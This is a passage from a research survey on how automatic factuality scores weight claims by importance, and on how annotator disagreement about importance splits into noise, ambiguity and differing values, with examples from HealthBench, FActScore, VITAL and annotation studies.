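| Niwa and colleagues | Main | 25% | All three label sets match on 48 of 50 claims |
| Wang and colleagues | Most important | 62% | None, labels settled by discussion |
| *WildClaims* | Check-worthy | 40% and 64% | Kappa of 0.67 and 0.58 |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Very relevant | 60–70% | Researchers usually accept the expert's label |

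The share of items with the top label ranges from a quarter to about two thirds. Much of this variation must come from the definitions, since "directly answers the question" is a stricter test than "very relevant". An evaluator could therefore make the same answer appear to have few or many important claims by choosing a different scheme.

### Do physicians agree more?

If annotators disagree because they don't know enough about the subject, experts should agree. This can be tested with HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 to evaluate AI models. In one part of it, 186 physicians judged whether AI answers met written criteria, for example on referring emergencies, expressing uncertainty or asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed all 60,896 of these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

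The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each of which paired one answer with one criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, so raw agreement was about 77%. But physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. That makes kappa roughly 0.36, lower than most scores for check-worthiness. OpenAI's own analysis found agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, and agreement in the same range between physicians and GPT-4.1.

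This is only an indirect test of agreement about importance. HealthBench gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points, but the physicians in this part of the study only had to say whether an answer met the criterion. They could have agreed on every judgement and still disagreed about the points. Importance still affects these yes/no judgements, because they have to decide whether an omission is serious enough to count. OpenAI's researchers list risk tolerance and perceived severity among the likely reasons for disagreement, along with ambiguous criteria and differences in specialty.

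Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the judgements by source to find out which reasons for disagreement matter most. Which physician made the judgement accounted for 2.4% of the variation, so very little came from some physicians being stricter in general. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, mainly because some criteria are easier to meet. Neither the physician nor the criterion accounted for the other 81.8%.

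A physician might also be consistently strict about one thing, such as emergency referrals, and relaxed about the rest. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for this, the large remainder didn't shrink, but about half of the criterion's share depended on which physician was applying it. That half is roughly 8% of all the variation, over three times as much as general strictness, and is what one would expect if physicians had different but stable priorities.

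Some of the remainder may be inconsistency. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how often they would have changed their own judgments. In a breast biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked at the same slide again repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category, only 53% of the time.

Specialists did no better in their own field, although the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had judged, so a real effect could have gone unnoticed. The clearest pattern concerned the users' messages, which groups of physicians had separately sorted by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

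| Uncertainty in the user's message | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more than usual when medicine had no clear answer, perhaps because they could agree that a good reply should admit this. They disagreed about twice as often when the user had left something out. A physician who doesn't know a patient's age or other illnesses has to imagine them, and two physicians may imagine different patients, for whom different advice is important. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even if users wrote clearer messages.

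## How do automatic factuality scores decide which claims matter?

Checking AI answers by hand is expensive. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 on each claim in their benchmark. Evaluators who want to compare many models therefore use software to score long answers, and the software needs a rule for how much each claim counts. The most common rule is to count all claims equally.

### FActScore

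Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the method that many later scores build on. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and scored the results in three steps:

1. Split each biography into atomic claims. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the list and human annotators corrected it.
2. Verify each claim against a chosen source, in this case the English Wikipedia.
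3. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims, then average the results over all the biographies that the system agreed to write.

ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each and scored 58%. Human annotation cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version in which language models split the text into claims and verify them. With the best settings for each system, the automatic scores were within two percentage points of the human ones.

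Min and colleagues explicitly assume that every claim is equally important. This is easier to defend for biographies than for most texts, because a request for someone's life story has no single correct answer. But the assumption has spread with the method. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the software with freely available models and kept the equal weights.

Even a simple average involves decisions about what matters. Annotators could label a claim "irrelevant", meaning it should be removed without being checked. However, the published percentages add up only if irrelevant claims stayed in the total, where they lowered the score as much as false ones. This mattered most for PerplexityAI, a search-based system that often copied irrelevant search results into its biographies. It scored 71.5%, but would have scored about 85% without the irrelevant claims.

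The score also doesn't account for omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but leaves out how she regained it and became queen.

### What happens when the key fact is wrong

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested how much a factuality score changes when an answer gets the main point wrong. They had GPT-4o write a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 questions from six existing datasets, then make two altered copies of each answer, one omitting the most important piece of information and one falsifying it. These answers form the VITALERRORS dataset. In the falsified answer about Geronimo's tribe, the first sentence says "Sioux" instead of "Apache", but the rest is unchanged, including a later mention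 of the Chiricahua Apache.

Wanner and colleagues compared FActScore with their own scores, called VITAL. For VITAL, GPT-4o reads the question and the list of claims from an answer, then labels each claim vital, okay or less important, whether or not it is true. One VITAL score is the share of vital claims that the reference documents support. Another flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support.

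| Questions | Measure | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Single-answer | Vital claims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Single-answer | Answers flagged | 45% | 42% | 90% |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended | Vital claims supported | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Open-ended | Answers flagged | 53% | 45% | 74% |

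On single-answer questions, falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by 6 points and the vital score by 24. Most of this difference comes from the number of claims each score divides by. An answer contained about 22 claims, of which GPT-4o classified four or five as vital. Both drops amount to roughly one extra false claim, but FActScore divides it by all 22 claims and VITAL by only the four or five vital ones.

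The flags are less precise than the jump from 45% to 90% suggests, because nearly half of the original answers were flagged too. In an even mix of original and falsified answers, about a third of the flags would be on originals. Some of the flagged originals may have contained real mistakes, and for others the reference documents may not have covered a true claim.

VITAL made less difference on open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o labelled 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer as vital, so the vital score stayed close to FActScore. Wanner and colleagues explain that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace or achievements. The weighting therefore has the least effect on questions where readers are most likely to disagree about which claims matter.

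Neither precision score detected when the key fact was missing, because precision measures only the claims an answer contains. To detect omissions, Wanner and colleagues used GPT-4o to prepare nuggets from the reference documents. On single-answer questions, removing the key fact cut the share of vital nuggets that an answer contained from 52% to 27%, but cut the share of all nuggets only from 28% to 19%.

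### Did the test measure what users care about?

GPT-4o wrote the answers, selected which fact to falsify and labelled the claims by importance. The experiment therefore shows that its importance labels work well for finding errors in facts that the same model rates as important. This is hardly a problem for the Geronimo question, where almost anyone would agree that the tribe is the key fact. For open-ended questions, the study doesn't show that users would have chosen the same facts.

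GPT-4o's label for a claim also changed with the rest of the answer. When asked who wrote Whitney Houston's "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", the original answer named the two songwriters, which GPT-4o labelled vital, and gave the song's release date of 1987, which it labelled less important. When the answer left out the songwriters, GPT-4o raised the release date to "okay". When the answer named the wrong songwriters, GPT-4o raised the claim that the pair wrote the song specifically for Houston from "okay" to vital. The question was the same each time, so a reader's needs would not have changed. This is a single example, but it suggests that evaluators should settle the weights before comparing answers.

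Wanner and colleagues recommend weighting claims by importance but leave open how to set the weights. They expect the weights would have to match users' preferences and might depend on the topic or type of question. They also tried giving each claim slightly less weight than the one ranked above it, but this assumes that no two claims are equally important, which they say is usually false.

### Weights from what models mention

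*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) weights each claim by how many of three strong models mention it. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus answer the same question, and software splits their answers into claims and combines them into one list, merging those that mean the same thing. A claim gets a weight of 4 if all three models mention it, 3 if two do, and 2 if only one does. The weights apply both to the accuracy of a new answer and to how much of the combined list it covers.

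This approach adapts the pyramid method, with models in place of human writers. It assumes that a fact is important if strong models tend to include it. Which facts count as important therefore depends on what the three models include, and indirectly on the people whose writing and ratings shaped them.

False claims are difficult to weight in this way. Ning and colleagues illustrate the need for weights with two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One correctly names the Zhuang but gives an outdated population figure, while the other names the Han, who are the majority. The second error is clearly worse. But strong models are unlikely to say that the Han are a minority, so the false claim would probably match nothing on the combined list. Ning and colleagues don't explain what weight such a claim should get. If it got the lowest weight, the method would treat naming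 the Han as a milder error than giving the outdated figure.

Ning and colleagues compared their weighted scores with the ratings of two reviewers with undergraduate degrees, who judged models' answers to 50 questions. The correlation was 0.70. They probably compared one average per model, because they evaluated nine models and the reported p-value of 0.036 is what a correlation of 0.70 would give with nine data points. With so few points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. They don't report how often the two reviewers disagreed, or whether equal weights would have matched the ratings just as well.

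Models' choices about which content matters may not reflect people's. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarise documents in 10 to 200 words, assuming that a model drops the least important content first. The models generally made similar choices. The researchers also asked 18 experts to rate how important it was for a summary to answer each of a list of questions, such as what a study's main result was. The correlation between experts ranged from 0.60 for meeting transcripts to 0.16 for astrophysics papers. The model whose summaries best matched the experts' ratings had an average correlation with them of only 0.35.

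The astrophysicists disagreed, for example, about whether a summary should explain a study's broader context. On a five-point scale, two gave this the lowest rating because experts would already know the context, two gave it a 3, and one gave it a 4. Counting how many models mention the context would produce a single weight that doesn't show this disagreement.

### Weights from asking a model

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, ask a model about importance directly. Their software searches for documents relevant to a question and extracts a list of facts that a good answer might include. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and for salience. The software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, giving each equal influence in the main version:

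importance = (relevance − 1) / 4 + (salience − 1) / 4

A fact with two 5s gets a weight of 2, a fact with two 3s gets 1, and a fact with two 1s gets 0 and no longer affects the score. Importance-weighted recall is the total weight of the facts an answer covers, divided by the total weight of all facts on the list. The weights apply only to omissions, so every false claim in an answer still counts equally.

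The relevance and salience ratings may partly measure the same thing. Jafari and colleagues define relevance as how much a fact helps answer the question, and salience as how central it is to the topic. But they instruct the model to rate salience by how important the fact is for answering the question compared with the other facts. A background fact that is central to the topic but doesn't help answer the question could therefore get a low rating on both.

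This method relies on one model's estimate of what a typical user needs. Jafari and colleagues report no comparison with human importance ratings, so they could not tell whether people disagree about the weights. They prefer the combined score partly because it gave the most consistent recall results across models and datasets. Consistency is useful in a benchmark, but it isn't evidence that the weights match what users want.

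An evaluator could also get two different sets of weights from the same model, depending on whether they ask it to rate importance or count what it mentions. In the study of summaries, the correlation between GPT-4o's importance ratings and the content of its own summaries was only 0.50.

### Comparisons with medical experts

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, used two models to grade clinical facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. A clinician graded 20 of the same facts without seeing the models' grades and agreed with the models on 14, for a kappa of 0.55. Of the seven facts that the models graded critical, the clinician graded four as only supporting. Similarly, at TREC, GPT-4o labeled more nuggets vital than human assessors did. With one clinician and 20 facts, however, the result can't show whether the models were too generous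 or the clinician was unusually strict.

Researchers also have to choose how much each error counts when experts grade its severity. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of AI medical advice, used an expert panel's ratings to classify errors as mild, moderate or severe. It weighted these levels 1, 8 and 24, so one severe error counted as much as three moderate ones. The researchers chose these weights from a range of options because this set kept the ranking of models stable. A doctor who thought one severe error was worse than ten moderate ones would need different weights, even if she agreed with every grade.

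### One answer, two readers

Suppose two people ask an AI model to tell them about a city museum. The answer makes ten claims. Nine are right, including the architect's name, but the tenth, that the museum is open on Mondays, is wrong. If all claims count equally, the answer scores 9/10, or 0.90.

One of the readers wants to visit on Monday. If the opening day matters five times as much to her as any other claim, the weights add up to 14 and the correct claims account for 9, so the answer scores 9/14, or 0.64. The other reader is a student writing an essay about the building. For him the architect's name has a weight of 5 and every other claim a weight of 1, so the answer scores 13/14, or 0.93.

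Now suppose that a second answer gets the opening day right but names the wrong architect.

| | Equal weights | Visitor's weights | Student's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening day | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Wrong architect | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The visitor and the student disagree about which answer is better, and neither is wrong. With equal weights, the two answers tie. An automatic method that gave extra weight to the opening day would score the second answer higher every time, and its output would not reflect the student's view. If it gave both claims a weight of 5, each answer would score 13/18, or 0.72, and they would tie again. This is similar to what happened when GPT-4o labelled more than a third of the claims in open-ended answers vital.

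Automatic weights remove disagreement about which claims matter from the data without resolving it. Individual labels from a panel of annotators can show a split vote, but a model that labels each claim once leaves no such record.

Still, weights that are approximate but consistent may be better than equal weights, which are also a judgement about importance and often a poor one. In the original answer about the Whitney Houston song, only two of the 22 claims name the songwriters. If both names were wrong and everything else was right, the answer would score 91% with equal weights, even though it failed to answer the question. A developer who trained a model to maximise such a score would also reward it for adding trivial true claims.

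Approximate weights can still help. If an automatic method gave the opening day a weight of 3 instead of the visitor's 5, the first museum answer would score 0.75, which is much closer to her score of 0.64 than the equal-weight score of 0.90 is. But if the method gave the extra weight to the architect, the answer would score 0.92, slightly further from her score than equal weights would put it. Rough weights are therefore most useful when nearly all readers would give extra weight to the same claim, as with the Geronimo question.

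A model's ratings may also be a reasonable guide to the priorities readers share. When GPT-4o rated importance directly in the study of summaries, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings, compared with about 0.37 between experts. Its ratings may reflect priorities that most of the experts shared. For open-ended questions, evaluators could use a model to weight the claims separately for several kinds of reader, such as the visitor and the student, and report a score for each. They would still need to check those weights with real readers.

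## How can noise be told apart from a difference in values?

The visitor and the student want different things from the museum answer, and they would still disagree after reading it more carefully. If they had agreed about the opening day but one of them had clicked the wrong button, the data would also show one "important" label and one "not important" label. An agreement score counts both cases as disagreement, so researchers need other evidence to find out why the labels differ.

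### Five causes of disagreement

Suppose two annotators read the news paragraph about Leeds and have to mark the claims that matter. They could disagree for at least five reasons:

- One of them makes a slip. She thinks the 1,200 cancelled operations matter but clicks "unimportant".
- The text is ambiguous. "The waiting list" could be the city's or the whole country's, and a doubling of the national list would affect far more people.
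- The instructions are vague. They ask for "important" claims, which one annotator takes to mean important to voters and the other to patients.
- The annotators know different things. One used to work in a hospital and can tell that 1,200 is a lot for one winter, while the other has no idea.
- They have different values. Both understand the text and the instructions and know the same facts, but one gives priority to claims that affect a few people severely, and the other to claims that affect many people slightly.

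Human label variation, a term Barbara Plank introduced in 2022, is broader than value pluralism, which covers only differences in values. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish human label variation from error by the reason behind a label. Carelessness and misunderstood instructions are invalid reasons and produce errors, whereas genuine ambiguity and subjectivity produce human label variation. Two people who share all their values could therefore label the waiting-list sentence differently without either making an error.

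The causes should respond differently when researchers ask again, rewrite the instructions or let the annotators talk.

| Cause | Same person labels again later | Clearer instructions | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Label often changes | Little effect | Annotator corrects it |
| Ambiguous text | Label may change | Help if they say how to read such text | Annotators notice both readings |
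| Vague instructions | Label usually stays | Disagreement falls | Annotators find that they applied different rules |
| Unequal knowledge | Label usually stays | Little effect | Disagreement falls once they share the facts |
| Different values | Label usually stays | Disagreement falls only if the instructions take a side | Disagreement remains unless someone gives way |

### What goes into a label

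Suppose annotators rate the importance of each claim from 1 to 5. A simple statistical model treats every rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item effect + annotator effect + annotator-by-item effect + occasion error

The item effect is how far a claim's average rating is above or below the overall mean. The annotator effect is strictness, so someone who rates everything half a point lower than her colleagues has an effect of −0.5. The annotator-by-item effect is how far a person's view of a particular claim differs from what her strictness and the claim's average rating would predict. Occasion error is the part of a rating that would have been different on another day, such as the effect of a slip or a passing mood.

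Suppose the overall mean is 3, the claim about cancelled operations has an item effect of +1, and an annotator called Priya has a strictness effect of −0.5. The model predicts a rating of 3.5, but she gives the claim a 5. The extra 1.5 points could be there because Priya cares more about hospitals than other annotators do, because she had just read a sad story about a cancelled operation, or both. We can't tell from one rating how much each contributed. More annotators and more claims would improve the estimates of the mean, the item effect and her strictness, but they wouldn't separate her values from the noise in that rating.

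If Priya rates the claim a second time, independently, her view of it is the same both times, so any difference between the two ratings comes from occasion error. Across many claims, half the average squared difference between people's first and second ratings estimates the variance of that error. Subtracting this estimate from the variance of the remainders, of which Priya's 1.5 is one, leaves the variance of the annotator-by-item effect.

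Psychologists have used this method to study first impressions. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, had students rate 200 photographs twice. For attractiveness, trustworthiness and dominance, the raters' stable personal taste explained about as much of the variation as their shared taste. Another group rated how much each face resembled their own parents, a question on which people can disagree completely without anyone being wrong.

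Kramer and colleagues also warn against Cronbach's alpha, a popular statistic that measures how reliable a panel's average rating is. In earlier research on attractiveness, it reached 0.95 even though personal and shared taste mattered equally. Averaging over many raters cancels out their personal tastes, so a panel's average can be very reliable even if few of its members would endorse it.

Sources of variation can differ greatly in size. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) asked three Bangla speakers how well emojis chosen by eight AI models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Of the variation they attribute to sentences, annotators and noise, 29.1% came from annotators' general strictness, 22.9% from annotators' reactions to particular sentences and only 7.3% from the sentences themselves, while 32.6% was residual.

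The 22.9% could be estimated because each annotator rated eight sets of emojis for every sentence. But nobody rated the same set twice, so the residual mixes random variation between occasions with stable opinions about particular emojis. The 29.1% is also hard to interpret. One annotator's average rating was 4.35 and another's was 2.86, which could reflect a difference in how much they liked the emojis or different ideas of what a 4 means. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* leaves general strictness out of its measure of personal taste for this reason.

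Random slips average out as annotators label more items, but stable differences between annotators don't. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that with three annotators, no number of extra sentences would produce a reliable ranking of the eight models. With the existing 290 sentences, a reliable ranking would require 27 annotators. One model, Claude 3 Haiku, came first or last depending on which annotator they left out.

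Some researchers call all of these differences noise. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) apply terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, to annotation. Differences in strictness are "level noise", and differences that depend on the case are "pattern noise". A judge who is harsh in general but lenient towards white-collar criminals adds pattern noise to sentencing. "Noise" is a fair word for that, because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. Priya's concern for hospitals would also count as pattern noise, but the equation can't show whether it is a flaw, because that depends on what the labels are for.

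### Asking the same person again

For yes/no labels, a simpler test is to compare how often annotators agree with each other and how often they agree with themselves when they label the same claim twice. Suppose all annotators judge every claim the same way, but each slips at random 5.3% of the time. Two labels match if neither is a slip or both are, which happens 0.947² + 0.053² = 90% of the time. This rate is the same whether the labels come from one person or two, so if random slips were the only source of disagreement, annotators would agree with each other as often as with themselves.

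Now suppose self-agreement is 90% and mutual agreement is 70%. Slips explain 10 points of the disagreement, and the other 20 points lie between people. The share of claims on which two people have different settled views is slightly higher than 20%, because a slip sometimes makes them agree by accident. If q is that share, then

mutual agreement = 0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q

With mutual agreement at 0.7, q is 0.25, so the two people have different settled views on a quarter of the claims.

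The test rests on several assumptions:

- Annotators don't remember their first labels. If random slips caused all the disagreement, true self-agreement would be 70%, but people who remembered and repeated two thirds of their answers would still appear to reach 90%.
- Their views don't change between the two passes. A real change of mind lowers self-agreement and makes slips seem more common than they are.
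- Slips are independent and about equally common for everyone. If one annotator never slips and another slips 20% of the time, their average self-agreement is 84% and their mutual agreement is 80%, even though they share every judgement.
- Both comparisons use the same claims, instructions and measure of agreement.

Even if all of this holds, much of the 20 points could come from something other than differences in values. For example, an annotator who misunderstands the instructions today will probably misunderstand them the same way next month.

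Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, ran the test on four language tasks: deciding whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or neither, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a word such as "it" referred to anything. They chose 50 items per task on which earlier annotators had disagreed a lot, and had 16 crowdworkers label them twice, two weeks apart.

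| Task | Agreement with others | Agreement with self | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Whether a word refers to anything | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

On average, annotators disagreed with each other on 33.3% of items and with their own earlier labels on 25.8%. Their own inconsistency could therefore account for about three quarters of the disagreement between them. Every annotator's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so the inconsistency wasn't limited to a few careless workers. People would probably be more consistent on more typical items, though.

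Stable disagreement was largest on whether one sentence follows from another, which sounds like a matter of logic. It was less than half as large for offensive language, where one would expect values to matter most. This suggests that much stable disagreement comes from different ways of reading a text or applying a rule.

Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two measures to sort items by cause. Low mutual agreement with high self-agreement would indicate subjectivity, while low scores on both would indicate ambiguity, difficulty or poor work. To check this, two researchers with relevant expertise labelled the items "subjective", "ambiguous" or "straightforward". Their labels showed no significant relationship with either measure. The two researchers also often disagreed with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, so the check was weak. Even experts can find it hard to tell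 why other people disagree about an item.

Few researchers ask annotators to label the same items twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported self-agreement. Where the timing was clear, most had repeated the items in the same session, when people may well remember their answers. Two studies found that consistency fell as the interval between labelings grew.

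Self-agreement also depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a Latin expert analysed the grammar of medieval documents and, weeks or months later, agreed with earlier decisions on the same or similar phrases more than 99% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose the better of two AI answers and repeated the task after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats inconsistency as a possible sign that the annotator had no genuine preference, so an unstable choice may not be a mistake.

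When researchers check whether an annotator is consistent, they can make it harder for the annotator to rely on memory. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs of AI answers after a long delay and in reverse order, and ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. *FABLES* (2024), a study of AI summaries of books, compared an annotator's labels for claims that had the same meaning but came from different summaries. Rewording a claim can slightly change its meaning, though, so a different label isn't necessarily a mistake.

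When one person labels the same text twice, the changes aren't always random, either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The new labels followed much the same sequence as the old ones, shifted by one step. This is a small study with only one expert, but it shows how a repeat test can count a coherent second reading as noise.

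*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses estimates of how often annotators agree with themselves to measure how well software matches their stable opinions. On a test of detecting toxic comments, software had scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.73 when its predictions were compared with each annotator's estimated stable opinion. A single prediction can't match every annotator when their stable opinions differ.

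### Instructions that prescribe one view or invite many

If vague instructions cause disagreement, clearer ones should reduce it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
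|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition didn't increase agreement, and the control group disagreed about much the same posts as the people who gave their personal opinions. Detailed guidelines increased agreement a lot, but this doesn't mean that most of the original disagreement was confusion. The guidelines got people to apply the same view, though not necessarily to hold it, since someone can find a post hateful and still report, correctly, that it doesn't meet the written criteria.

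New instructions are a good test for vagueness only if they clarify the question without answering it. Asking annotators to mark claims that are "important to a patient waiting for an operation in Leeds" specifies a purpose but leaves the judgement to them. "Mark every claim containing a number above 1,000" would produce near-perfect agreement but wouldn't help explain why people had disagreed.

Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators should choose between these approaches based on how the dataset will be used. Descriptive instructions invite annotators to give their own views, as in a survey. They suit researchers who want to know what people believe, but a representative survey needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. Disagreement is also harder to interpret, because the instructions don't specify a right answer that would expose a mistake.

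Under prescriptive instructions, annotators must apply one view, such as a social media company's content policy. Any disagreement then means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. The chosen view is also written down, so outsiders can criticise it. However, someone has to decide which view to prescribe, and they may ignore minorities. No guidelines cover every case, so annotators sometimes still have to use their own judgement.

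Röttger and colleagues warn that a dataset built without a clear choice between capturing the range of views and applying one view consistently may do neither. ClaimBuster's labels have some of this problem, since they come from neither a survey of the public nor a written policy.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they used for each label. If two annotators disagree about the cancelled operations and one cites "public spending" while the other cites "common knowledge", the guidelines need an order of priority. If both cite "possible harm", they disagree about how much harm is enough to make a claim matter.

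### Discussion, reasons and background

Discussion can correct slips and fill gaps in knowledge, but many projects require annotators to reach a consensus, which can hide remaining disagreement. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three raters scored the difficulty of each test question, and whenever their scores were two or more points apart, they discussed the question until they agreed. Researchers could check whether anyone still disagreed by letting annotators relabel privately after the discussion.

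Researchers can also ask annotators to explain their labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues do this in two rounds. Annotators first give a reason for each label, then judge whether the reasons are valid. A label with no valid reason is probably an error, and a disagreement is probably legitimate if both labels have valid reasons. But people can invent a good reason for a careless choice, so an explanation is only partial evidence.

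Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied why annotators disagreed in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 42.6% of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, the annotators were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that people differ on when offensive language becomes hate speech.

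The highlighted words give this some support. In 58% of cases where two annotators split between these labels, both had highlighted at least half of all the words that either had highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels, so inattentive reading is an unlikely explanation for their disagreement. But vague instructions about where hatred begins could produce the same result.

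Their other evidence is weaker. Annotators disagreed about 68% of offensive posts, 51% of hateful ones and 36% of normal ones. But "offensive" is the middle category, so random one-step errors would also make it the most disputed label, because annotators can mistake an offensive post for either a hateful or a normal one.

Muhumuza and colleagues admit that three annotators per post are too few to tell real differences in threshold from noise, since one annotator may have misread the post. An annotator who is strict in general would still stand out across the many posts she labelled. But the data cannot show whether her view of any one post was stable, because she labelled each post only once.

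If labels vary with annotators' politics or experience, the disagreement can't be purely random. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes earlier research in which feminist and anti-racist activists' labels for hate speech differed systematically from those of crowdworkers. The cause could be values, but activists may also recognise coded insults that other people miss, so a link between labels and background isn't enough to show a difference in values.

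Disagreement can reflect values even when it isn't linked to demographic traits, because two people of the same age, sex and party can have very different priorities. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic traits explain little of the disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging word similarity. They also report that people's moral values predict their judgements of offensiveness better than their location or cultural background does. Researchers who want to test for values should therefore measure them directly.

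*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noise from their labels. The model estimates the right label separately for each group of annotators, which preserves systematic differences between groups. It beat traditional methods on artificial data that contained such differences. With real annotators, the results depend on choosing the right groups, because an annotator who consistently holds an unusual view can still look unreliable within a group.

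### Should datasets preserve disagreement?

Dawid and Skene's method treats disagreement as error, which is sensible when the question has one right answer, such as whether a sentence contains a date. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves "noise" for variation caused by mistakes or poor methods, and uses "signal" for disagreement on tasks where people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

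Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement often contains information about the item, because people disagree more when a text is ambiguous. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces how this idea, and later Plank's, changed how researchers evaluate software. They can compare predictions with a soft label instead of counting matches with a gold label. If 60% of annotators call a claim important and a model predicts 70%, the model is off by 10 percentage points for both "important" and "unimportant", a total distance of 0.2.

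Soft labels preserve annotators' mistakes as well as their opinions. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) points out that the raw shares therefore overstate how ambiguous a text is, and corrects for this by estimating each annotator's error rate. Soft labels also don't guarantee a better model. When Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on soft labels and another on majority labels, both were right on about 58% of disputed posts. The soft-label model was less confident when it confused hate with offence, which could help a moderator decide what to review.

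Researchers who want to keep different views in the data call their approach perspectivism. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, which publishes every annotator's labels, from a strong one, which also uses the disagreement to train and evaluate models.

Xu and colleagues go further and argue that human label variation should be a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it embodies the diversity of human values. On this view, researchers should preserve it even if doing so doesn't improve a model's performance. The argument is more convincing for variation that comes from values than for variation from other sources. If two annotators disagree only because "the waiting list" is ambiguous, changing it to "the city's waiting list" doesn't discard either annotator's point of view.

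They accept that some situations require a single decision, and compare them to a court that issues one ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions. A fact-checking team could similarly agree on a list of claims to check and record who would have chosen differently, and why.

Perspectivism has critics too. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, examine common assumptions about why annotators disagree, including some that perspectivists have yet to address. Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, questions perspectivism's idea of truth and considers annotation as managed labour. Xu and Jurgens cite Valette's work for the point that detailed labelling schemes can inflate disagreement when poor working conditions make people less consistent. Anyone using a dataset that keeps every label could then mistake a tired worker's errors for a difference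 in perspective.

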